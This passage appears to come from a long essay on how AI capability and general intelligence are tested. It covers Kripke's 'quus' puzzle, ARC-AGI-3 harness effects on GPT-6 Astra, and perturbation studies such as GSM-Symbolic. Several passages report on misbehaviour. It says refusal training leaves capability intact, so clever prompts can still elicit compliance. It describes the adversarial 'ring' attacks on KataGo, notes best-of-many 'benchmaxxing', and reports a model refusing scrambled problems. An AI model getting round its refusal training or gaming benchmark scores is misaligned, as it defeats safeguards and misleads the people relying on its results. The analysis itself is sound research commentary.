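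The distinction is useful for models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves the capability in place, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can still get the model to comply. A model that never tried under any prompt would resemble Lehrer's man with the sweets. They admit that such a model would be a problem for their definition, and suggest requiring that the model have some real chance of trying.

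A system can also do well on a test by using shortcuts instead of the ability the test is meant to measure. BERT, an earlier language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found that its results were consistent with simple shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. When they wrote examples for which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, its performance fell.

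Harding and Sharadin's account of capability doesn't require transfer. They allow that someone who had memorised every Ming vase would be able to tell real ones from forgeries. A model could therefore have a capability in their sense without being general, like Block's table. But a model can also try to learn an unfamiliar kind of task and succeed, and testers can look for that capability in the same way.

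### What a finite record leaves open

A model that forgets to carry and one that adds properly both get 23 + 34 right, so a test containing only sums without carrying can't be used to distinguish them. Saul Kripke turned this problem into a famous puzzle in 1982. He defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all her past answers fit both operations, so they don't show whether she should now answer 125 or 5 to 68 + 57. Nelson Goodman had earlier raised the same kind of problem with colours. Every emerald examined so far is green, but also "grue", which means green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise.

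A test result can fit an enormous number of different capabilities. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another. If a system gets 1,000 of these sums right, it might get each of the other 7,100 right or wrong, so the result is compatible with 2^7100 (about 10^2137) patterns of success and failure.

Random sampling removes most of this uncertainty if the question is only about two-digit sums. Suppose the system would fail on 1% of them, or 81 of 8,100. A random selection of 1,000 sums would miss all 81 failures less than once in 40,000 tries. But a system that adds two-digit numbers perfectly and answers 5 to anything longer would pass every such test, however large the sample. Sampling supports conclusions about the range of tasks sampled, and transfer concerns tasks outside that range. A performance definition with a fixed list of tasks therefore has an advantage,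 because testers can sample from the whole list.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives a less contrived example from an AI system. Opus 4.7 won the first level of a game in 37 actions with a false theory that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the error didn't matter, but the second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. The first win was consistent with either a correct or a mistaken understanding of the game. The model's failure on the second level and its written reasoning showed that its understanding was mistaken.

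A second benchmark can also help show whether a high score reflects a general ability. Opus 5, a later model, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, which ARC Prize credited to better reasoning. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, where it roughly tied with two other models. We can't tell from the ARC score alone whether Opus 5 became better at working out rules in general or mainly at games like ARC's.

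Harding and Sharadin accept that a model's behaviour is never enough to establish which capability it has, and they recommend examining its internals as well. Kripke doubted that looking inside a machine would be enough either. Any real adding machine eventually breaks or runs out of memory, so to say how it would continue under ideal conditions, we must already have decided what it is supposed to compute. He asked how he could know what he would do if someone stuffed extra matter into his brain to let him handle longer sums. Engineers can run a version of this experiment on a language model by giving it more memory.

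### One model, two scores

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had puzzled its researchers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's confusion to the official harness. Sol reasons privately before each move, and the harness discarded this reasoning right after the move. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans and insights that had led to them. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

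The researchers changed two settings. They kept Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next, and they replaced an overlong history with a summary, a technique called *compaction*. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much text produced. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, and Sol now finished all six. The gain is large, but smaller than The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* suggests. The article compares the 38.3% with an official score of 7.8%, but OpenAI's figure for the same public games in the official harness is 13.3%.

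ARC Prize later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways on games outside the public set. Its *standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* uses the company's own features to keep the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and to compact long histories. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, which set how much the model reasons before it acts.

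| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted 99.9% is the best of the six Provider Adapter results. The fair comparison is at maximum effort, where Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness, but by only about three with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, so extra computation can't explain their higher scores.

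The bottom row doesn't clearly fit the simplest explanation, that Astra improved because it could remember its reasoning. If Astra did no private reasoning at that setting, it had none to remember, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from something else, perhaps the way the Provider Adapter handled the rest of the history. Testers could find out by turning on each feature separately.

ARC Prize also compared Astra with people. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The people had no scratch pad, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. In this respect, Astra's situation was closer to theirs with the Provider Adapter than with the standard harness, although stored text is more exact than human memory.

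### Did the harness hide the ability or supply it?

On one reading, Astra could work out the games all along, and the standard harness masked this ability as foam masks the fragility of a glass. The model's parameters were the same in both set-ups. Nothing in the Provider Adapter was specific to the games, and it preserved only information Astra had received from the games or generated itself. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning kept and uses the same settings in its products, so the standard harness discarded reasoning that Astra normally keeps.

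On the other reading, the Provider Adapter supplied part of the ability. To learn a game over hundreds of moves, a player has to choose what to remember, and software that does this for the player is doing some of the learning. The Next Web objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down.

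Suppose a woman forgets her thoughts after every move in a game and has only a list of her moves and a pad for short notes. She might reason brilliantly during each move and still play badly. If a doctor cured her and she began to win, we would say her illness had hidden a talent for games. But if she won because an assistant kept telling her which of her ideas were worth pursuing, we would give the assistant some of the credit.

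Keeping Astra's reasoning is more like the cure, because it only preserves what Astra produced. Compaction could be like either the cure or the assistant, depending on whether Astra or a separate program chose what the summary left out. If Astra chose, the choice was part of its own play, whereas a separate program making that choice was something like the assistant.

The comparison fails in one respect: a healthy person's memory is part of her, so it is clear what she is like without help. A language model's parameters don't change during a game, and in both harnesses the software around it has to supply the record of earlier moves. Without that record, the model would see a single frame and have to guess. So there is no score for the model on its own that testers could treat as the true one.

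Harding and Sharadin think the boundary of a model is largely a matter of convention. They count only the parameters and architecture as the model, and treat everything else as background conditions. By their definition, Astra can finish these games, because it reliably does so under some conditions. But they add that sufficiently complex software around a model amounts to a new model, and they don't say how complex it has to be.

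One way to judge whether a score reflects the system's own capability is to ask who supplied the knowledge. The Decoder reports that Chollet rules out harnesses that people built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings available to every user, if testers report them and the cost. A change that removes a real obstacle should also help across many games, as the Provider Adapter did but the Duke harness did not.

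Settings that help on many tasks could still be supplying the answers, as a pocket calculator does for every sum. But a calculator makes almost anyone good at arithmetic. Sol had much the same memory settings as Astra and reached only 38.3%, on public games that seem to have been easier for it than the private ones. If the settings had supplied the solutions, Sol should have done much better. Masking is therefore the better explanation of Astra's low score, at least where the ability in question is working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The standard harness also revealed a real weakness in Astra, which is much worse at choosing its own notes than at playing.

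In a third set-up, a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs. For one maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers couldn't run code. Astra wrote the programs itself, though, so they arguably count as part of what it can do.

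ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI recommends tests that match real-world use, which is good advice for a customer who wants to know what a product will do. But OpenAI decides what normal use is and can change it. If another business built a product on Astra without the memory settings, the 62.7% score would matter more to its customers.

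### How to keep capability claims testable

A model's defender can blame any failure on the set-up, sometimes correctly. ARC Prize had attributed the failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, including their failure to use what they had learned on earlier levels, to the models themselves. OpenAI later examined Sol and traced similar behaviour largely to a harness that discarded what the model had worked out. But if every failure may be due to the set-up, no result could show that a model lacks a capability.

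Harding and Sharadin's definition is open to this abuse because it requires only that *some* suitable conditions exist. Reliable success in one set-up can support a claim of capability, but failure in many set-ups doesn't rule out success in another. The claim becomes testable when its defender specifies the conditions. For example, it is very hard to refute the claim that Astra can finish unfamiliar games under some conditions, but a test could refute the claim that it can finish at least 95% of them for under $25,000, with its reasoning kept and its history compacted.

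Trying many set-ups and reporting the best result also inflates scores. Suppose a model's typical score on a benchmark is 50%, and chance moves each run up or down with a standard deviation of five points. If a company tries 20 set-ups that make no difference, its best score will be about 59% on average. The Next Web quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call re-running tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing". A company can avoid this inflation by choosing its set-up on public games and then running it once, unchanged, on private ones.

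An explanation based on the test's set-up should also yield a prediction. If Sol failed because it kept losing its reasoning, then similar settings should help other models with the same problem, on games that OpenAI didn't choose. ARC Prize came close to testing this with Astra, whose score at maximum effort rose 36 points from 62.7%. Had the score not risen, OpenAI's explanation would have been doubtful, and it would have been right to drop it, or at least not to replace it immediately with another excuse.

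If a system still fails after testers have removed every obstacle anyone can name, the failure is good evidence that it lacks the capability. Firestone applies this reasoning to Nim's signing and to the networks that couldn't learn "same" and "different". Someone might still devise a test that Nim would have passed, but the burden is on them to produce it.

People who credit a *success* to the set-up should meet the same standard. If they think a harness supplied the ability, they should say which part of the work it did and predict what will happen if the harness no longer does that part, or if a much weaker model uses the same harness.

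## What does failure on an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar parts show?

Even when testers can rule out a faulty set-up, a failure may not show how much the system lacks. A program that adds well in ordinary notation but badly in another might have memorised its sums, or it might use a sound method but struggle with the unfamiliar notation. Many disputed cases involve an *unfamiliar configuration*, an arrangement of familiar elements that is new to the system, such as ordinary chess pieces on odd squares. René Descartes thought that every machine would eventually face a situation it couldn't handle, and that its failure would reveal that it was a machine.

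### Descartes's argument

In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people. He thought such a machine might utter words but could never arrange them in enough ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. He also thought it might do many things better than we do but would be bound to fail at others.

1. A machine acts only through the arrangement of its parts, and it needs a particular arrangement for each particular action.
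2. Life presents so many situations that no machine could, in practice, contain an arrangement for each.
3. Every machine will therefore fail in some situations.
4. Reason is a universal instrument, which serves in every kind of situation.
5. So a thing that fails in this way does not act from reason.

The first step fits Block's table, which stores a separate reply for every conversation, and Shieber's estimate of the table's size supports the second step. But the first step is false of machines in general. The rule for carrying in addition is a single arrangement that gives the right answer to endlessly many sums. A programmable computer can follow any procedure written as a program, without being rebuilt. Descartes was thinking of clocks and moving statues, for which the first step was reasonable.

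The fourth step is also doubtful. If it means that a reasoning being always succeeds, nobody has reason. If it means only that a reasoning being can make a sensible attempt at anything, one failure proves little, because sensible attempts often fail. Descartes needed some way to distinguish a failure that rules out reason from an ordinary mistake.

He came closest in his remarks on animals. Many animals, he wrote, show more skill than we do in some actions and none at all in others, much as a clock tells the time better than we can. He took this unevenness as evidence that they work by the arrangement of their organs. Unevenness shows that an ability isn't universal, but not that the animal or machine has a separate arrangement for every action, since one mechanism can serve many actions without serving all of them.

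A more modest claim survives these objections: a system that stores its cases separately will fail when someone rearranges the parts.

### Do some combinations bring others with them?

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar idea to argue about the structure of minds in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and called this property *systematicity*. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book lacks it, because she can know one phrase without knowing its rearrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that a fluent speaker represents a sentence by combining representations of its parts according to rules, so she can also represent every other combination the rules allow.

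Their target was the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. They argued that engineers could build a network that handled one of the two sentences and not the other, so the theory that minds are networks doesn't explain why people always handle both. They added that if a network did build its sentences out of parts, it would just be one way of running the kind of rule-based system they favoured.

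The main reply is that a network can learn to be systematic without built-in rules. Paul Smolensky showed how a single pattern of activity could encode who loves whom in a way that let the network recover the parts. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found evidence both for and against this reply. In 2018 they trained networks on commands such as "walk twice", along with the bare command "jump", and then tested them on combinations such as "jump twice". The networks got about 1% right. In 2023 they trained a network on a long series of small made-up languages in which word meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorising them didn't help. On a new language of this kind, people were right about 80% of the time, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes.

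Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the system's systematicity came from special training, when it should have come from the system's design. That answer may save their claim about what explains human thought, but it doesn't justify inferring that a system will fail on new combinations just because it is a neural network. People's score of 80% also suggests that human systematicity has limits.

### Chess masters and scattered pieces

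People can also lose an impressive ability when familiar parts are rearranged. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

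Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise thousands of common groupings of pieces and remember each as a unit, rather than having better memories in general. Their experiment had only three players, so it could easily have missed a small difference. Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later studies in 1996 and found that strong players usually keep some advantage with random positions, though a much smaller one, probably because someone who knows so many groupings will find a few even in a random position.

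A master's memory for positions therefore transfers over a narrow range, but nobody infers that masters can't think. They can still work out moves from a strange position. Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura were already leading grandmasters at ordinary chess when they won the official world titles, in 2019 and 2022, for a form of the game that shuffles the back row of pieces. The failure on scattered pieces shows which mechanism was behind *recall*. It would be a mistake to draw conclusions from it about everything a master can do with a chessboard, or to judge all of a machine's abilities by a similar failure.

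### A raised paddle and an encircled group

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Ken Kansky and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game well, but its play collapsed when they raised the paddle slightly. A person would hardly need to relearn the game, because she thinks of the paddle as the thing that stops the ball, wherever the paddle is. The network had evidently learned responses tied to the layout of the screen.

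The closest counterpart today is ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored nearly full marks on games it hadn't played before, as long as it kept its reasoning between moves. Its success shows that the Breakout network's weakness isn't inherent to neural networks that play games, though that network, which had seen only one game, still failed.

In Go, two players place stones and try to surround each other's groups. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring-shaped group, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. The second program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. One of the researchers, an amateur, learned its method and won 14 games out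 of 15 against KataGo without a computer's help.

KataGo seems to have learned a way of judging whether groups are safe that works for nearly every shape in normal play but fails for rings. It plainly hadn't memorised its games, since almost every game of Go soon reaches a position nobody has seen before. In 2024, members of the same team tested three defences, including further training against the attack. The defences often stopped the attacks they were built for, but newly trained attackers still got through, mostly with other versions of the ring. A person who understands why the ring is in danger can recognise the next one, but KataGo's extra training had apparently covered more examples without teaching it the general principle.

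The comparison with people is not quite fair, though. The attackers practised against a fixed copy of KataGo for a huge number of games. Nobody can test a human champion this way, so we don't know how many such blind spots a champion has.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Researchers can test language models by changing a task's rule while keeping its method the same. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this for 11 tasks, including addition in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 25 and 36 in base 9, you add 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1. The answer is 62, rather than 61 as in base 10. Someone who understands carrying only needs to change when they carry.

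A model might fail only because it didn't understand the instruction. To check for this, the researchers added an easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9. The results below are for GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, when asked to reason step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base 10, then base 9) | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
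| Working out what a program does (lists numbered from 0, then from 1) | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows (true premises, then false ones) | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects on a map (normal, then turned by 180 degrees) | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100.0% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had some transferable skill but also relied heavily on procedures that worked only under the usual rule. The arithmetic results support both conclusions. How common a base was mattered more than how close it was to base 10. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, which appear more often in text because programmers use them, but 39% in base 9, which is closer to base 10.

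When GPT-4's instructions included 16 worked examples, however, its score rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained in base 9. But improving that much after 16 examples also shows quick learning, which definitions based on learning require. The researchers did not test people, but they suspected that people would also do worse if hurried and would recover if given time.

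A longer dispute is about letter puzzles. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people say *ijkm*, and so do language models. *Response* (2023) tested GPT-3 with an invented alphabet beginning x, y, l, k, w, in which the letter after k is w. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* reports a similar experiment by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, in which people stayed accurate with shuffled alphabets but the GPT models got worse. Mitchell considers "doing the right thing in a new situation" the core of understanding.

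*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether the models had taken in the new alphabet by asking them which letter came before or after a given one. They were generally right, which suggests that the failures had another cause. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) offered a better explanation. Some of the hardest puzzles required moving more than one place along the alphabet, which requires counting, and language models were bad at counting items in a list. When GPT-4 could write and run a short program to count, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. On those puzzles, at least, it could find the analogy but had failed at the counting needed to apply it.

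### The kiwi problem and its successors

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school math word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did better on the originals than on a typical set of new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

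The researchers also added remarks that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered one small model's accuracy by more than 65%, and the accuracy of even o1-preview, then one of the best models available, fell significantly. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching problems to patterns in their training data rather than reasoning formally.

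The evidence from new names and numbers has since weakened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Many models did decline together, but this could be because they all faced the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model would have looked worse on the replacements.

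The eight models also failed for different reasons. One stopped losing accuracy when it could write programs to do the arithmetic, which points to weak arithmetic skills. Another recovered when the worked examples listed the quantities under headings, so it had probably been losing track of what each number referred to. Only two models failed in ways that Długosz and colleagues could not explain except as reproducing patterns from training. The researchers didn't re-test the effect of adding irrelevant remarks, like the one about the kiwis, and they left out the leading commercial models.

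More recent models do much better. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the same 100 problems in seven ways and to various degrees, making over 4,000 tests. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98% on the originals. Its score, weighted towards the most heavily altered problems, was about 97% both after rewording and after irrelevant sentences were added. Gemini 2.5 Flash held up nearly as well. An older and weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, fell from 89% to 68% when the problems contained irrelevant sentences. However, Golsefid kept the original numbers and answers, so a model that had memorised an answer could still have given it. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the numbers in a multilingual version of the benchmark. Every model except the strongest, Gemini 3.0 Pro, lost at least 6.5 points when new numbers were combined with irrelevant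 remarks.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tried much stranger changes on much harder problems, taken from a competition for talented high-school students, in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They reversed the words, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text in a grid that snaked back and forth. They also told the model exactly how to undo the change. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Some smaller models with freely available parameters did well on the normal text but lost around half their accuracy on the changed text.

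Even the strong models had odd gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on one set of problems when the text snaked horizontally and 65% when it snaked vertically, though the two tasks are nearly the same for a person with a pencil. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to lose 52%, but most of that loss came from refusals to answer, perhaps because its safety training had taught it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to trick it.

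Smaller models still do worse on tests that change a rule. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) reports that three of them scored 24 to 36 points lower when researchers altered rules such as the order of operations in arithmetic. Training had rewarded the models only for correct final answers. Some wrote down that addition now came before multiplication, but then multiplied first. Rewarding their individual reasoning steps reduced the drop.

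Models have had even more trouble with pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested whether models could count the pieces in altered chess starting positions. Three models that reason before answering got somewhat more than 26% right, and two that answer directly got less than 10%. The models seem to have given the number of pieces a chessboard normally has. Chess masters also rely on knowing what boards usually look like, but a master with time to look would count the pieces.

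*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested open-ended reasoning about what would follow if some fact were different. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 64.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1. Both have plenty of room for improvement, but tracing long chains of consequences is hard even when no fact is changed, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the difficulty came from the altered fact.

### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

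Researchers call a task unfamiliar in at least three senses. It may be new to the system's designers, absent from the system's training data, or different in structure from anything in that data.

A task can be unfamiliar in one sense and familiar in another. An engineer who has never heard of base 9 may build a model whose training data includes a dozen lessons on it. A kiwi problem with new numbers may be absent from the training data but have exactly the same structure as a thousand problems in it. Wu and colleagues wanted tasks that departed from the usual conditions, and they say they didn't try to guarantee that their altered tasks were absent from the training data.

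Whether a task is new to the designers matters when we want to know whether they supplied the solution themselves, which was Chollet's worry about hand-written programs. If the task is absent from the training data, the system can't have recalled the solution from there. Neither is enough to show transfer across different kinds of task, because the tasks must also differ in structure. That difference is hard to measure, because a system that has seen both kinds of problem many times may treat two that look unrelated to us as versions of the same problem.

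Different precautions ensure different kinds of novelty. A test set that is hidden, or written after training ended, keeps only the exact questions out of the training data. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Templates like those of Mirzadeh and colleagues can generate endless questions with new numbers but the same structure. Changing a rule alters the structure but may make the task harder. If the test is an unsolved problem in mathematics or science, nobody can have published the answer.

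### A system that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed restricting the training data instead of keeping the test secret. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He says that if it could, "that would be AGI".

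The choice of date makes this a good example of familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and a prediction that the Sun would bend starlight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Nobody yet had the theory that put these together.

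The test would be hard to run cleanly. Much of the surviving text from before 1911 is available in later editions, whose introductions and notes could reveal the answer. The experimenters also know the answer, and could steer the system towards it just by choosing which question to ask. There is also far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a failure might reflect a shortage of data.

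Success on Hassabis's test would be excellent evidence of transfer, since the system couldn't have read the theory anywhere. It would be weaker evidence of generality, because a system might rediscover general relativity and still be very bad at everyday planning. Failure would show almost nothing, because every physicist alive in 1911 except Einstein would probably have failed too, and we don't say that they lacked general intelligence. The test is best understood as a sufficient condition for one part of what people mean by AGI. A larger set of smaller rediscoveries, from different fields and with different cut-off dates, would be better evidence of breadth and would also let a system partly succeed.

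### Four explanations of a failure

When a system fails on an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar parts, it may have transferred nothing, or it may transfer what it has learned over a narrower range than people do. It may also be responding to features that people don't notice, or the test may have been unfair.

A neural network may rely on features that people don't notice. Researchers have long known that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network call a dog a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, attributes this to such features rather than to a malfunction, as many had assumed. The researchers altered pictures so that, for example, a dog still looked like a dog to people but counted as a cat for the network, and they labelled that picture "cat". They then trained a new network only on these seemingly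 mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the original errors were just a malfunction, the new network should have learned nothing useful, but it got about 63% right on a standard set of small pictures with ten categories, where guessing would give 10%.

The tiny changes must therefore have contained real information about cats that people can't see but that also occurs in normal pictures of cats. A network that relies on this information generalises well to new photographs, so it isn't memorising. It fails when someone changes the invisible pattern, because the evidence it was using has changed even though the picture looks the same to us.

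Not every feature that people overlook is informative in this way. The Yale Review describes a network that learned to recognise dangerous skin lesions partly from rulers in the photographs, because doctors had more often placed a ruler next to malignant lesions. Its trainers could see the rulers but didn't at first realise that they mattered. Such a clue stops working when the photographs come from a clinic that uses rulers differently.

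A single failure is usually compatible with all four explanations. A pattern of results can separate them.

| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| No transfer | The system fails on new cases even when the rule is unchanged, and learning one variation doesn't help with the next |
| A narrower range | It handles small changes in structure, and its success falls as the changes grow |
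| Features people miss | Changes that people can't see or consider irrelevant alter its answers, and restoring the feature restores its success |
| An unfair test | It succeeds once testers clarify the instructions, match the difficulty or supply a missing tool, or people fail under the same conditions |

On this evidence, complete absence of transfer is the rarest of the four. Lake and Baroni's 2018 networks came close to it with "jump", but GPT-4 in base 9 did not, because it got more than a third of the sums right and improved sharply with examples. A narrower range fits GPT-4 better, though the range depended more on how common a rule was than on how much the rule differed from the usual one. A narrower range also fits KataGo, which plays well from many new positions but goes wrong on one family of shapes.

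The same failure can have more than one explanation, as with the smaller models' trouble with scrambled text. Text reaches a language model in chunks of several letters, so scrambling it breaks up units that people don't know are there. But Golikov and colleagues also found that these models did worse on an ordinary problem when they had to solve several others first. Unscrambling a problem takes a lot of writing, so the models may have lost accuracy partly because they had written so much before starting the mathematics. Testers could check this by giving the models the unscrambled problem after an equally long but unrelated task. If they still did well, the scrambling itself would be the cause.

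Errors are often more informative than scores. Suppose a model asked to add in base 9 keeps answering 61 to 25 + 36. It is using the base-10 rule out of habit, despite the instruction. If its answers are random instead, it has no working method for base 9. Testers can tell these failures apart only by choosing questions on which the two rules give different answers, which here again means sums that require carrying.

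One failure in Golsefid's tests is hard to classify. When a problem left out essential information, all four models pointed this out more than 90% of the time. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed this out only 7% or 8% of the time, and otherwise did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, did so 47% of the time. The three stronger models may be able to reject only some kinds of bad question. But their instructions required a final number, and an impossible premise, unlike missing information, doesn't stop anyone from calculating one. Many schoolchildren would do the same. Giving the problems to people under the same instructions, and to the models with explicit permission to reject a question, would show how much of the failure is due to the models and how much to the test.

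## Are human beings general, given how uneven their abilities are?

People are the usual standard for general intelligence, partly because they are the only example nearly everyone accepts. But people fall for trick questions, and nobody is good at everything. If gaps in ability can show that a machine isn't general, they might show the same about people. The best-known evidence that human intelligence *is* general is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists found more than a century ago.

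### Why scores on different tests go together

In *“General Intelligence,” Objectively Determined and Measured*, the British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) compared three gradings of 24 schoolchildren's intelligence with how well the children could tell apart sounds, lights and weights. All nine correlations were positive, averaging 0.38 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. After he corrected for measurement errors and for influences such as musical practice, his estimate rose to about 0.58, though he admitted that some of the corrections were rough.

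Later researchers found positive correlations among almost all mental tests, including tests as different as finding synonyms and memorising digits. Spearman summarised the pattern with a single number for each person, the general factor or g. In the simplest version, a person's score on a test is

$$\text{score} = \text{loading} \times g + \text{specific part}$$

A test's loading is how closely it tracks g, and the part of a person's score specific to that test is unrelated to her other scores. The correlation between two tests is therefore the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 correlate at 0.48.

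A general factor, g, follows mathematically whenever all the tests correlate positively. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore regard g as a sophisticated way of restating the correlations. They compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarizes a person's income, education and social position but doesn't cause her to earn a high income.

### What could produce g?

Spearman's own explanation was a common cause, a single property that varies from person to person and affects every kind of thinking. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a set of cheap thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because they all respond to the temperature. The paper's main objection is that psychologists have looked for a common cause of intelligence for a century without agreeing on what it is.

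Van der Maas and colleagues favour a model in which abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated arguments, and following arguments teaches her new words. In their equation, ability i has level x and grows at rate a. K is the level it would reach without help from other abilities, and M is how much ability j helps it:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

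Growth stops when each ability equals its own K plus the help it gets from the others. Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and M is 0.2 in both directions. A child who would have reached 10 in vocabulary and 5 in reasoning without this help reaches about 11.5 and 7.3. If the two K's are unrelated across children and vary equally, the final levels still correlate at about 0.38, even though no common cause raises both abilities.

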